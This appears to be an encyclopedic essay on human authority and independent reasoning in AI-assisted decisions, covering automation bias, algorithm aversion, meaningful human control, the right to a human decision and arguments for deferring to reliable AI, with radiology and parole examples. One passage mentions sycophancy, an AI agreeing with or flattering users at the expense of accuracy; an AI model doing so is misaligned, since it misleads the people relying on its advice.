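# Human Authority and Independent Reasoning in AI-Assisted Decisions

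## Basic ideas about advice, authority and independent judgement

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system produces a recommendation, a score or an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Doctors, judges, loan officers and military targeting analysts work this way, as does anyone who asks a chatbot a question before making a decision. In full automation, by contrast, the system acts without a person's approval. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how much knowledge, time and power a person needs for the decision to be their own, and about whether confident machine advice weakens the reasoning of people who follow it.

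Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied a commercial AI system for reading mammograms. The system grades each case as "no findings" or as low, medium or high suspicion, and marks regions that look abnormal. The radiologist sees this output and then gives each breast a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each category comes with a recommendation about follow-up or biopsy, so moving a breast from 3 to 4 can send a patient for a needle biopsy. The software analyses only two-dimensional images, but the radiologist also has tomosynthesis, which reconstructs the breast in thin slices, and so sometimes has evidence that the software did not receive.

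Cîrlig and colleagues had ten radiology residents rate 223 breasts unaided and then, four weeks later, rate them again with the AI output and their own earlier ratings in view. The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. For each change they had to pick a reason: the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, or something else. Either of the first two reasons can lead to the same new rating. A radiologist who follows a marker back to the image and sees a mass there has new evidence of her own. If she sees nothing new and changes her rating anyway, she is deferring, which means adopting a source's judgement because it comes from that source.

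Deferring to an AI system can be reasonable. Sánchez (2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. A radiologist who ignored such a system altogether would probably miss cancers she could have found.

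### Control over a decision and reasoning for oneself

The radiologist has decision authority over the scan if she has the recognised and usable power to settle the case and answers for the result. Signing the report does not by itself give her that authority. She also needs procedural autonomy, meaning real control over how she reaches the decision, including the power to reject advice. The hospital affects this control as much as she does, through how many scans she must read in an hour, whether the software lets her enter a different rating, and what happens to her when she disagrees with it.

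Epistemic autonomy is the capacity to form and revise beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons. These include reasons for trusting other people, since nobody can check everything alone. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat epistemic autonomy as a matter of degree. Its typical features include working things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, and forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences. The paper's example is Agnes, who corrects her prose with the writing assistant Grammarly at age nine and later as a professional editor. Her autonomy in using it is minimal as a child and high as an editor, though the software is the same. Similarly, the same marker on a mammogram might greatly reduce a new resident's autonomy but leave an experienced radiologist's almost untouched. Epistemic autonomy also includes suspending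 judgement when one does not know enough to answer, as the radiologist does when she asks for an ultrasound before committing herself.

A person can reason well and still lose control of a decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes physicians who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a decision-support system. Doing so may get them flagged as "overprescribers", which would damage their reputation and possibly lead to the loss of their licence. A physician may therefore examine the patient, conclude that the recommendation is wrong, and still follow it. The paper also cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because they lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. This case is milder, since the judges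 kept the power to decide and chose to use the tools to protect themselves. In both cases the problem comes from incentives, and better individual reasoning would not remove it.

People can also keep their authority but lose their independent judgement. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, and left them free to answer as they liked. Those who consulted the chatbot mostly adopted its answers, even when these were wrong. A radiologist can be in the same position if she has a working override button and a supportive head of department, but no habit of looking at the image before she looks at the software's marker. Giving her a stronger right to overrule the software would not make her judgement more independent.

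### What philosophers mean by "procedural"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy, in a broad sense, as governing oneself by considerations that are in some way one's own. Philosophers call an account of autonomy "procedural", in an older use of the word, when it judges a choice by how the person formed it, whatever the person chose. Under such an account, someone who decides, on reflection, to live under another person's orders can count as autonomous.

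Harry Frankfurt supplied the most influential model of autonomy. He observed that people have desires about their desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to be moved by that craving. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. This was a theory of free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, and later writers adopted it as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin stressed that a person's reflection must be free of influences that subvert it, such as manipulation or coercion. He later dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do.

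One difficulty is that someone who has manipulated a person's desires may also have shaped her opinion of them. Adding a third level of judgement to check the second only moves the problem up a level. John Christman proposed a historical account, in which a person's autonomy now depends on the processes by which she came to be as she is. Defenders of "substantive" accounts think that no procedural test is enough. On some of these accounts, a person whose choices others tightly constrain lacks autonomy, even if she entered that condition freely. Theorists who accept this give up neutrality, because they must rule out some ways of life that people have reflectively chosen.

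The radiologist does not lose autonomy by the philosophers' procedural standard merely because she follows the AI. If she has thought about the system's record and settled on a policy of accepting its "no findings" verdicts, that policy can be fully her own. In the following chapters, "procedural autonomy" has the plainer meaning given earlier, a person's control over how she reaches a decision. A radiologist who is free to overrule the software but has stopped responding to evidence against it still has this control, but she may fail the philosophers' test, which also considers the state of her reflection.

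### Automation bias

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a simulated engine fire an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% followed the advice, although cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Automation bias is this tendency to follow an automated cue, or to assume nothing is wrong when there is no cue, despite available evidence to the contrary.

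The pilots committed an error of commission by acting on a wrong cue. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a pilot on autopilot may let the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift. The radiologist commits an error of commission if she rates a breast as more suspicious because of a marker when the tomosynthesis slices show harmless overlapping tissue. She commits an error of omission if she passes over a visible mass because it has no marker.

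Following a faulty tool counts as automation bias only if the person had evidence that contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues add that this evidence must be within practical reach, so that someone with the expertise the role demands could recognise the conflict. An operator whose workload makes checking impossible therefore does not show automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts approved targets generated by the Lavender system after a few seconds each. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use of the system, not of automation bias. This restriction keeps an organisation from blaming the effects of its own staffing decisions on a psychological weakness in its employees.

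Psychologists explain automation bias in two ways. Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues argued that people follow the machine's cue to save the effort of checking. Others argue that people trust the machine too much, believing it is more capable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues build on this disagreement to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A person with the weak form never consults the contrary evidence, while a person with the strong form sees it and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and make a separate moral argument about the strong form.

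Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form of automation bias with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. For the strong form, they cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

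That way of counting is open to doubt. A pathologist who defers whenever she feels unsure and the software disagrees is following one policy throughout, but her deference is counted as good sense or bias depending on whether the software turns out to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that an unsure person who follows a usually reliable system is being rational. They reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the user is. Their example is a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but accepts the scoring system's "high risk" label, even though he knows that its data underrepresent people with irregular earnings like this applicant. The reply succeeds here because the loan officer has a specific reason to distrust this particular score, whereas the pathologists may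 have had no such reason to distrust their software.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, provides firmer support. Participants studied a stranger's record in a game of trust and judged whether the stranger would cooperate. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated themselves, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These participants had formed a definite contrary view from the evidence, and the AI label led many of them to act against it.

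### Algorithm aversion and the two ways to misjudge advice

People can also trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In the paper's example, a driver leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. She shrugs it off, but if her GPS had made the same mistake, she might well refuse to trust it next time.

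In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The model's forecasts were more accurate, but across the five studies people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. A radiologist who sees the software mark a harmless shadow may likewise discount its next ten markers, even though some are correct.

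Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, while over-reliance and under-reliance occur in particular cases. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. The distinction is useful because a person can over-rely without being biased, if she had no way of telling that the advice was wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, think this is the usual situation with AI. A radiologist operating an MRI scanner can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath, knows that the image will be inaccurate, and pauses the scan. An AI classifier usually gives no comparable sign when a case is unlike its training data, so its user knows its general accuracy but has little to tell her which outputs to check.

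### Epistemic authority, offloading and surrender

How far the radiologist should rely on the software depends partly on whether it is an epistemic authority for her, meaning a source in a much better position than she is to know about some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The source must have this advantage in a given domain at a given time, and must be able and prepared to help the person reach her goal, such as a true belief. The person must also correctly believe that the source meets these conditions. An authority need only be well ahead of the person asking, whereas an expert must surpass most of the community, so a resident can be an authority for a patient but not for a senior colleague. Software might be an authority for the radiologist on small abnormalities in flat images but not on the slices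 it never analyses.

Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, a view they call preemption. Lange rejects preemption for AI but thinks people should, by default, defer strongly to a system with a well-established advantage.

A person can hand over part of a task and still keep the judgement. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines offloading as "the use of physical action" to reduce the mental demands of a task, which includes actions as simple as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. With tools, offloading means giving a defined task to the tool while keeping control of the reasoning. For example, a radiologist who measures a lesion and uses a calculator to work out its volume has offloaded the arithmetic, but she still chooses the measurements and the formula and decides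 what the volume means for the patient.

Suppose the radiologist instead describes the lesion to a chatbot, asks whether it needs a biopsy, and copies the reply into her report. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. In their scheme, a person who offloads starts thinking, gets help from the system and then uses the result in her own reasoning, whereas someone who surrenders has at most a brief intuition before adopting the system's answer. The radiologist could use the same chatbot without surrendering, by asking it for reasons against her diagnosis and checking each one on the images. Unlike automation bias, surrender can occur when the AI is right and no evidence points the other way. Shaw and Nave accept that it can be the best policy where the system is statistically superior. However, the person may not notice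 that she has surrendered, and may mistake the machine's reasoning for her own.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the radiologist should do. Some hold that the decision must be hers, so that she can refuse the advice and justify the result by the facts of the case, however good the machine's record. Others answer that she should defer to an AI that is demonstrably more reliable, because second-guessing a better judge adds errors. A third group values independent reasoning for its own sake and would protect it even if decisions became somewhat less accurate. A fourth doubts that individuals can check the AI well enough and wants laws and institutions to do it. Much of this disagreement depends on facts. If human reviewers seldom catch the AI's mistakes, keeping a person in charge protects patients very little, and the case for deference or institutional checks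 gets stronger. Other relevant questions are whether confident answers displace people's own judgement and whether personalised ones steer what they believe, especially given sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If reliance brings deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, then deferring now will leave fewer people able to check the AI later. People also disagree about remedies. Showing the AI's uncertainty can help only to the extent that people use the information and the AI's calibration is good, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Friction, a deliberate step that slows acceptance of advice so that the person thinks first, takes time on every scan, and its value depends on whether the radiologist does think.

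## The view that a person must hold the decision

Suppose a prisoner applies for parole and a risk-assessment tool rates him as likely to reoffend. A member of the parole board has the rating, his file and an hour with him at a hearing. Suppose too that the tool predicts reoffending better than board members do. Defenders of human authority hold that the board member should still make the decision, by judging his case with the rating as one piece of evidence. They usually limit this claim to decisions about things like liberty, health or livelihood, and they have to accept that people will sometimes make mistakes the tool would have avoided.

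### Answering for the decision

The prisoner can ask why he must stay in prison. Whoever answers for the decision owes him reasons that bear on his case, such as what he did and how he has behaved since. Jovchevski and colleagues call these first-order reasons. A board member who simply deferred can offer only a second-order reason, that the tool is usually right. They think this is not enough when she followed the rating despite seeing evidence against it, which is strong automation bias. Organisations keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that someone will treat the machine's recommendation as open to challenge, and she did not do that. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that her mistake is morally more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous system that someone had openly put in charge.

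Second-order reasons are often good ones. A judge who relies on a DNA laboratory cannot explain the chemistry, but nobody thinks she has therefore failed to answer for her verdict. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check. They object only when the person has evidence against the recommendation. Even then, a defender of deference might accept the answer "when I disagree with the tool, I am usually wrong". The prisoner could reply that this explains the board's trust in the tool but nothing about his own case.

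*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) warns that doctors who lose control over an AI system may be less able to justify their decisions to patients or live up to their professional standards.

### Judging another person's fate

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that handing over such decisions would be a moral loss even if human experts agreed with every one the AI made. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which everyone deserves for being a human moral agent. A person who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for that person's life and endorses the decision as her own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". Someone who only reports a system's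 output does not do this, and the system is unable to because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and the vulnerability that humans share. The duty is especially clear where a role already connects the two people, as with a doctor and her patient.

Critics of autonomous weapons make a similar argument, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount. These critics hold that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so letting it decide whom to kill disregards the humanity of the people it may kill.

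Susienka thinks the decision-makers also lose something. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may come to doubt the law behind it. If officials and citizens stop making such judgements, Susienka expects them to feel less responsible for their society.

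Susienka's objection to statistical judgement is weak. She argues that an AI would judge the prisoner by statistics about people like him, and that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. But board members also generalise from prisoners they have known, and a well-founded probability is evidence about an individual. Her argument from respect does not need this objection, but it does depend on the human decider paying real attention, which many do not. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that standing before an official who sums you up in a few minutes and may dislike you can be humiliating, and that an impersonal machine might be easier on a person's dignity. Susienka would let people choose an AI's decision, for instance if they have suffered biased treatment from human judges. On that reading, the prisoner has a claim to a human decision but may waive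 it.

### The values a decision must weigh

A risk score does not determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. If the board releases only prisoners with very low scores, it will hold many who would never have reoffended. If it also releases prisoners with higher scores, some of those it releases will commit crimes. Designers make similar choices when they build the tools. In Susienka's example, a bank may want its credit model to avoid risky loans above all, even if it turns away some reliable borrowers. Fairness between groups requires another choice. Huq notes that equalising one common measure of false positives in bail tools across groups makes another unequal. More accurate predictions would not settle which measure to equalise.

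In medicine, many of the relevant values are the patient's. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's Autonomy in the Face of AI Support*, say that doctors must combine an AI's recommendation with the patient's preferences, and that following the recommendation against those preferences would be a new kind of paternalism. For example, a system may correctly predict that surgery offers the longest survival to a patient who would rather have a shorter life without a long recovery.

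This argument shows that people have to choose the values, but it does not show that the person handling the case should choose them. A legislature could set one parole threshold for everybody, and that might be fairer than leaving it to each board member's temperament. The board member's judgement matters most for considerations that the legislature did not foresee.

### The claimed right to a human decision

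If officials have these duties, the prisoner may have a right to insist that officials fulfil them. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Susienka cites Huq as a supporter of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article argues against one, at least as a general right against the state. Huq says that because people shape every such tool when they design it, the right has content only if it requires human judgement after the tool has classified someone.

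Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects each. He rejects accuracy as a ground because machines generally make fewer errors than people at the tasks both can do. He also rejects the argument that taking part in one's own case is valuable in itself, because criminal defendants usually take part through lawyers. A prisoner may hope for mercy from a human official, but nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary.

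A more promising reason is that the person may have information the tool lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a claim to federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that we should judge a system of review by all its results, since a reviewer who corrects the error in Taylor's case may make new mistakes in others. Several studies found that when probation officers overrode risk-assessment tools, the predictions became less accurate. Huq also notes that after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

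Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees in *The Right to a Human Decision* that this right has failed to ensure accurate decisions or protect dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

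The evidence about probation officers seriously weakens the case for human review as a way to improve predictions. The sentencing evidence is weaker, because larger differences between judges show inconsistency, but show error only if the guidelines had prescribed the right sentences. Huq also says that machines should not make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. The board's decision requires a prediction, which Huq would give to a machine, and a judgement about how much risk the public should bear for one man's freedom. A defender of human authority can therefore accept much of Huq's argument, let the tool make the prediction, and leave the judgement to the board.

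### The decider's own autonomy

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias interferes with the decider's autonomy. In their example, software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees irregular, spiky edges and knows the patient has a long history of smoking, both well-established warning signs. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient without follow-up because she thinks the system is more reliable than she is. Procedural theories of autonomy generally require that people do not act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible. Her action conflicts with her own judgement, so Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that it is not autonomous.

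However, she may have changed her mind. Someone who knows that spiky edges are a warning sign can consistently accept that this particular nodule is benign if she thinks the system judges nodules better than she does. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that their argument does not cover people who are unsure of their own assessment, and they offer another for those cases. To hold beliefs autonomously, a person must be able to revise them. She can keep trusting a system that is reliable overall after one wrong output. But if she keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs and never trusts the system any less, she is probably not using her capacity to revise her beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues do not say how many errors it takes. She also needs feedback to notice the errors. A board member never learns whether a prisoner she kept inside would have stayed out of trouble, so she may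 still trust the system only because she has had no chance to check it.

Jovchevski and colleagues' remaining argument draws on substantive theories of autonomy, some of which require certain attitudes towards oneself. A person who defers despite contrary evidence may no longer see herself as a legitimate authority on the decision. They blame this largely on her workplace, where she may have to give a long justification whenever she departs from the recommendation, and on computers' reputation for objectivity. They cite an experiment in which 84 college students rated the same advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. This explains how deference could weaken a person's confidence in her own authority, but a confident doctor might also defer for good reasons and stay just as confident.

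Buijsman and colleagues focus on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular field of skill. It has two parts, skilled competence and authentic value-formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and it depends partly on metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, because a doctor has to sense when to stop relying on a tool and start checking it, and AI software seldom warns her.

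Authentic value-formation is the capacity to form one's own values and preferences in the field. Values can change and still be authentic, but only if the person can notice the change, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deeper commitments. For instance, a board member who works for years with a very cautious tool might come to demand near certainty before releasing anyone, without ever deciding to.

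The evidence for such shifts in values is still thin. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors after they stopped using it. In another, people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant tended to adopt its slant on social media, and most did not notice it. The first experiment measured classification errors rather than values, and neither followed people through years of professional work, so the claim about long-term effects is an extrapolation. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if she produces better software with AI. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

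### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person "in the loop" may have no meaningful control, for instance if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

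They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for their own actions. On their theory, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outside may see that he ought to help a person in the street and still fail to go, so his behaviour does not respond to reasons in the right way. Someone under the influence of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these two requirements to people and machines working together, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

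- **Tracking:** a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or devices separate a human being from the final effects.
- **Tracing:** the system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

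Tracking requires more than good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A parole tool could similarly score well by relying on prisoners' home addresses, which the board may consider irrelevant.

Tracing requires a single person who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility.

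Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A system can track the reasons of lawmakers or designers, and the person who understands it may have finished her work before the prisoner applied for parole. A fully automated parole scheme could therefore satisfy both conditions in principle. Meaningful human control supports the demand that someone answer for the outcome. Anyone who thinks the prisoner also deserves a judgement from the person in front of him needs an additional argument like Susienka's.

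### What usable authority requires

To hold the decision, the board member must be able to overrule the tool, know the relevant facts, have enough time and training, and not suffer for disagreeing. We can see that each condition is necessary by removing them one at a time.

Her judgement can't change the outcome unless she has the power to override the software. If the software issues release orders only for prisoners with low ratings, a prisoner with a higher rating will go back to his cell even when she concludes that he is safe.

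She could also have the power to reject the rating but lack the information she needs. If the rating counts an arrest that was a case of mistaken identity, and she sees only the final number, she has no reason to reject it. Funer and Wiesing argue that a doctor in a similar position need not understand how the system reached every recommendation, but must know enough about its quality and limits to judge whether a recommendation suits a particular patient.

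Reviewers can make little use of information they don't have time to read. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for rulings on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a result, which a human referee would then review. In five minutes, the referee may be able to read the recommendation but would hardly have time to compare it with the transcript of a contested hearing.

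A board member who has the whole file and enough time to read it may still lack competence. If she does not know that "high risk" describes a group in which, say, four in ten reoffend, she may think this man is almost certain to reoffend. Funer and Wiesing want doctors to learn what a system's error rates mean, what task it was built for, and how using it affects their own skills.

Finally, she must be free to disagree without penalty. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agrees with the tool signs the decision, while one who disagrees revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The investigation might be a sensible way to find the tool's faults, but a referee with a long queue of cases may prefer to avoid it. Funer and Wiesing warn that without legal protection, doctors' fear of being sued could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands". A person who answers for a decision should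 be able to give reasons for it, so asking for them is not itself a penalty. But requiring reasons only for disagreement creates pressure to agree, which an employer could reduce by reviewing a sample of agreements just as closely.

These conditions let people use their authority but do not ensure that they do. Scholars also disagree about how long people should keep it. Funer and Wiesing think a doctor's freedom to decide is only a means to the patient's good, so she has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably serves patients better, although she may depart from it when she has arguments about the particular patient. Their defence of her authority therefore weakens as AI improves. Susienka thinks the patient is owed a human judgement however good the AI becomes, so her defence does not weaken in this way.

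### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that human supervisors of AI could end up in this position. This is a serious objection to the view that a person must hold the decision, because a rule that requires a human signature may give the prisoner no real human judgement and give the agency an employee to blame when a released prisoner commits a crime.

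Defenders can reply that people should be blamed only for what they could control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call it unfair to hold people responsible when they lacked the relevant control, and expect such charges to be hard to enforce in court. Their example is a pilot whose collision-avoidance system prevents him from doing what he should. He may be responsible for the accident if he could have checked the system before the flight and did not. But if he made the proper checks and an engineer or inspector had failed at an earlier stage, they are responsible. Designers also have a duty to make such checks feasible for users. By this reasoning, if a referee has five minutes per case and misses an error she could have found only in an hour, the officials who set the schedule should be blamed instead of her.

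Employers can also give people jobs in which they have real control. Buijsman and colleagues advise against jobs whose main task is correcting an AI. They cite a trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. The radiologist judged every scan herself and never had to overrule the AI. This approach took less work and detected more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists.

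The reply explains well who deserves blame, but it does not make employers provide the time and protection that real authority needs. Many employers adopt AI to save those costs, and getting a signature costs them much less than an hour of careful review. If an agency will not pay for the review, defenders of human authority should oppose its use of the tool for such decisions, or at least insist that the agency itself answer for the results.

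## The view that people should defer to more reliable AI

If the parole board's tool predicts reoffending better than the board's members do, defenders of deference think the members should accept its predictions. A member who relies on her own will make more mistakes, keeping some people in prison who would not have reoffended and releasing others who go on to commit crimes. These mistakes harm other people, so defenders argue that she needs a better reason to risk them than wanting to judge for herself. The argument is strongest on questions that have a factual answer, and its defenders can, like Huq, leave the board to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

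### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz developed the main argument for deference as part of a theory of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book, as Jäger (2022) recounts in *Epistemic Authority*. It has four steps:

1. A person identifies a kind of question on which an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does.
2. Suppose she makes up her own mind about each case and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight, so that she sometimes switches to it.
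3. Where she ends up agreeing with the authority, she makes mistakes at the authority's rate. Where she still disagrees, she makes mistakes at a higher rate.
4. She can therefore match the authority only by adopting its verdict every time.

Suppose a radiologist and a software system each judge whether 1,000 scans show cancer. The software is wrong about 100 scans and she is wrong about 200, including 60 that they both get wrong. They disagree about 180 scans, and the software is right about 140 of these. If she always follows her own judgement, she makes 200 mistakes, and if she always follows the software, she makes 100. If she sides with the software in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to make 150. She could beat the software only if she had a way to pick out the 40 scans on which it is wrong and she is right.

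Zagzebski drew a stronger conclusion, the preemption thesis, that an authority's verdict should replace the radiologist's own reasons. As Baril explains in a review of Zagzebski's book, the radiologist's reason for accepting the verdict also does not depend on what the verdict is. If the software had called the same scan clear, she would have had just as much reason to believe it was clear.

The track-record argument does not fully support this thesis, because the radiologist could adopt every verdict and still count her own reading as extra support whenever it agreed. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann offers a different argument. Suppose a pupil learns that, according to Einstein, two events are not always either simultaneous or not simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and took it into account. If she weighs her experience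 against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice, and any conclusion that differs from his is probably less rational. Her experience is no longer evidence on the question, just as an object's red appearance is no longer evidence of its colour once she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where she has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers.

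Critics object that preemption requires people to follow absurd advice. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Jennifer Lackey argues that a patient who has set her own reasons aside has no grounds left for rejecting this advice. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks that the doctor's verdict displaces her medical reasons for doing so, but that she may still use other reasons, such as never having heard of anyone being prescribed so many pills. He accepts that following the advice could be rational in a community cut off from all other medical knowledge.

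That conclusion is hard to accept, but expert claims that seem absurd are often true. Grundmann gives the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. A radiologist who rejected every verdict that seemed absurd to her would lose the software's help in some of the cases where her intuition is worst.

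### Whether an AI can be an epistemic authority

On one common view, an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Many AI systems would fail this test. Rico Hauswald argues that philosophers should revise the view, and that an authority needs only to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange agrees that some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". They already give advice and outperform people in some fields. Users cannot follow their reasoning, but patients often cannot follow a human specialist's reasoning either. Baril reports that Zagzebski's theory counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

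Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability gives human experts a reason to be careful, but we can establish reliability without it, as we do when we test a thermometer. The objection is stronger as a point about who must answer to the prisoner or patient affected by a decision, because an organisation that tells its staff to defer to AI still owes that person an answer.

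Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar criticism by another philosopher. They say that comparing AI with human experts doesn't require claiming that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. The track-record argument assumes even less, because it depends only on which party makes fewer mistakes.

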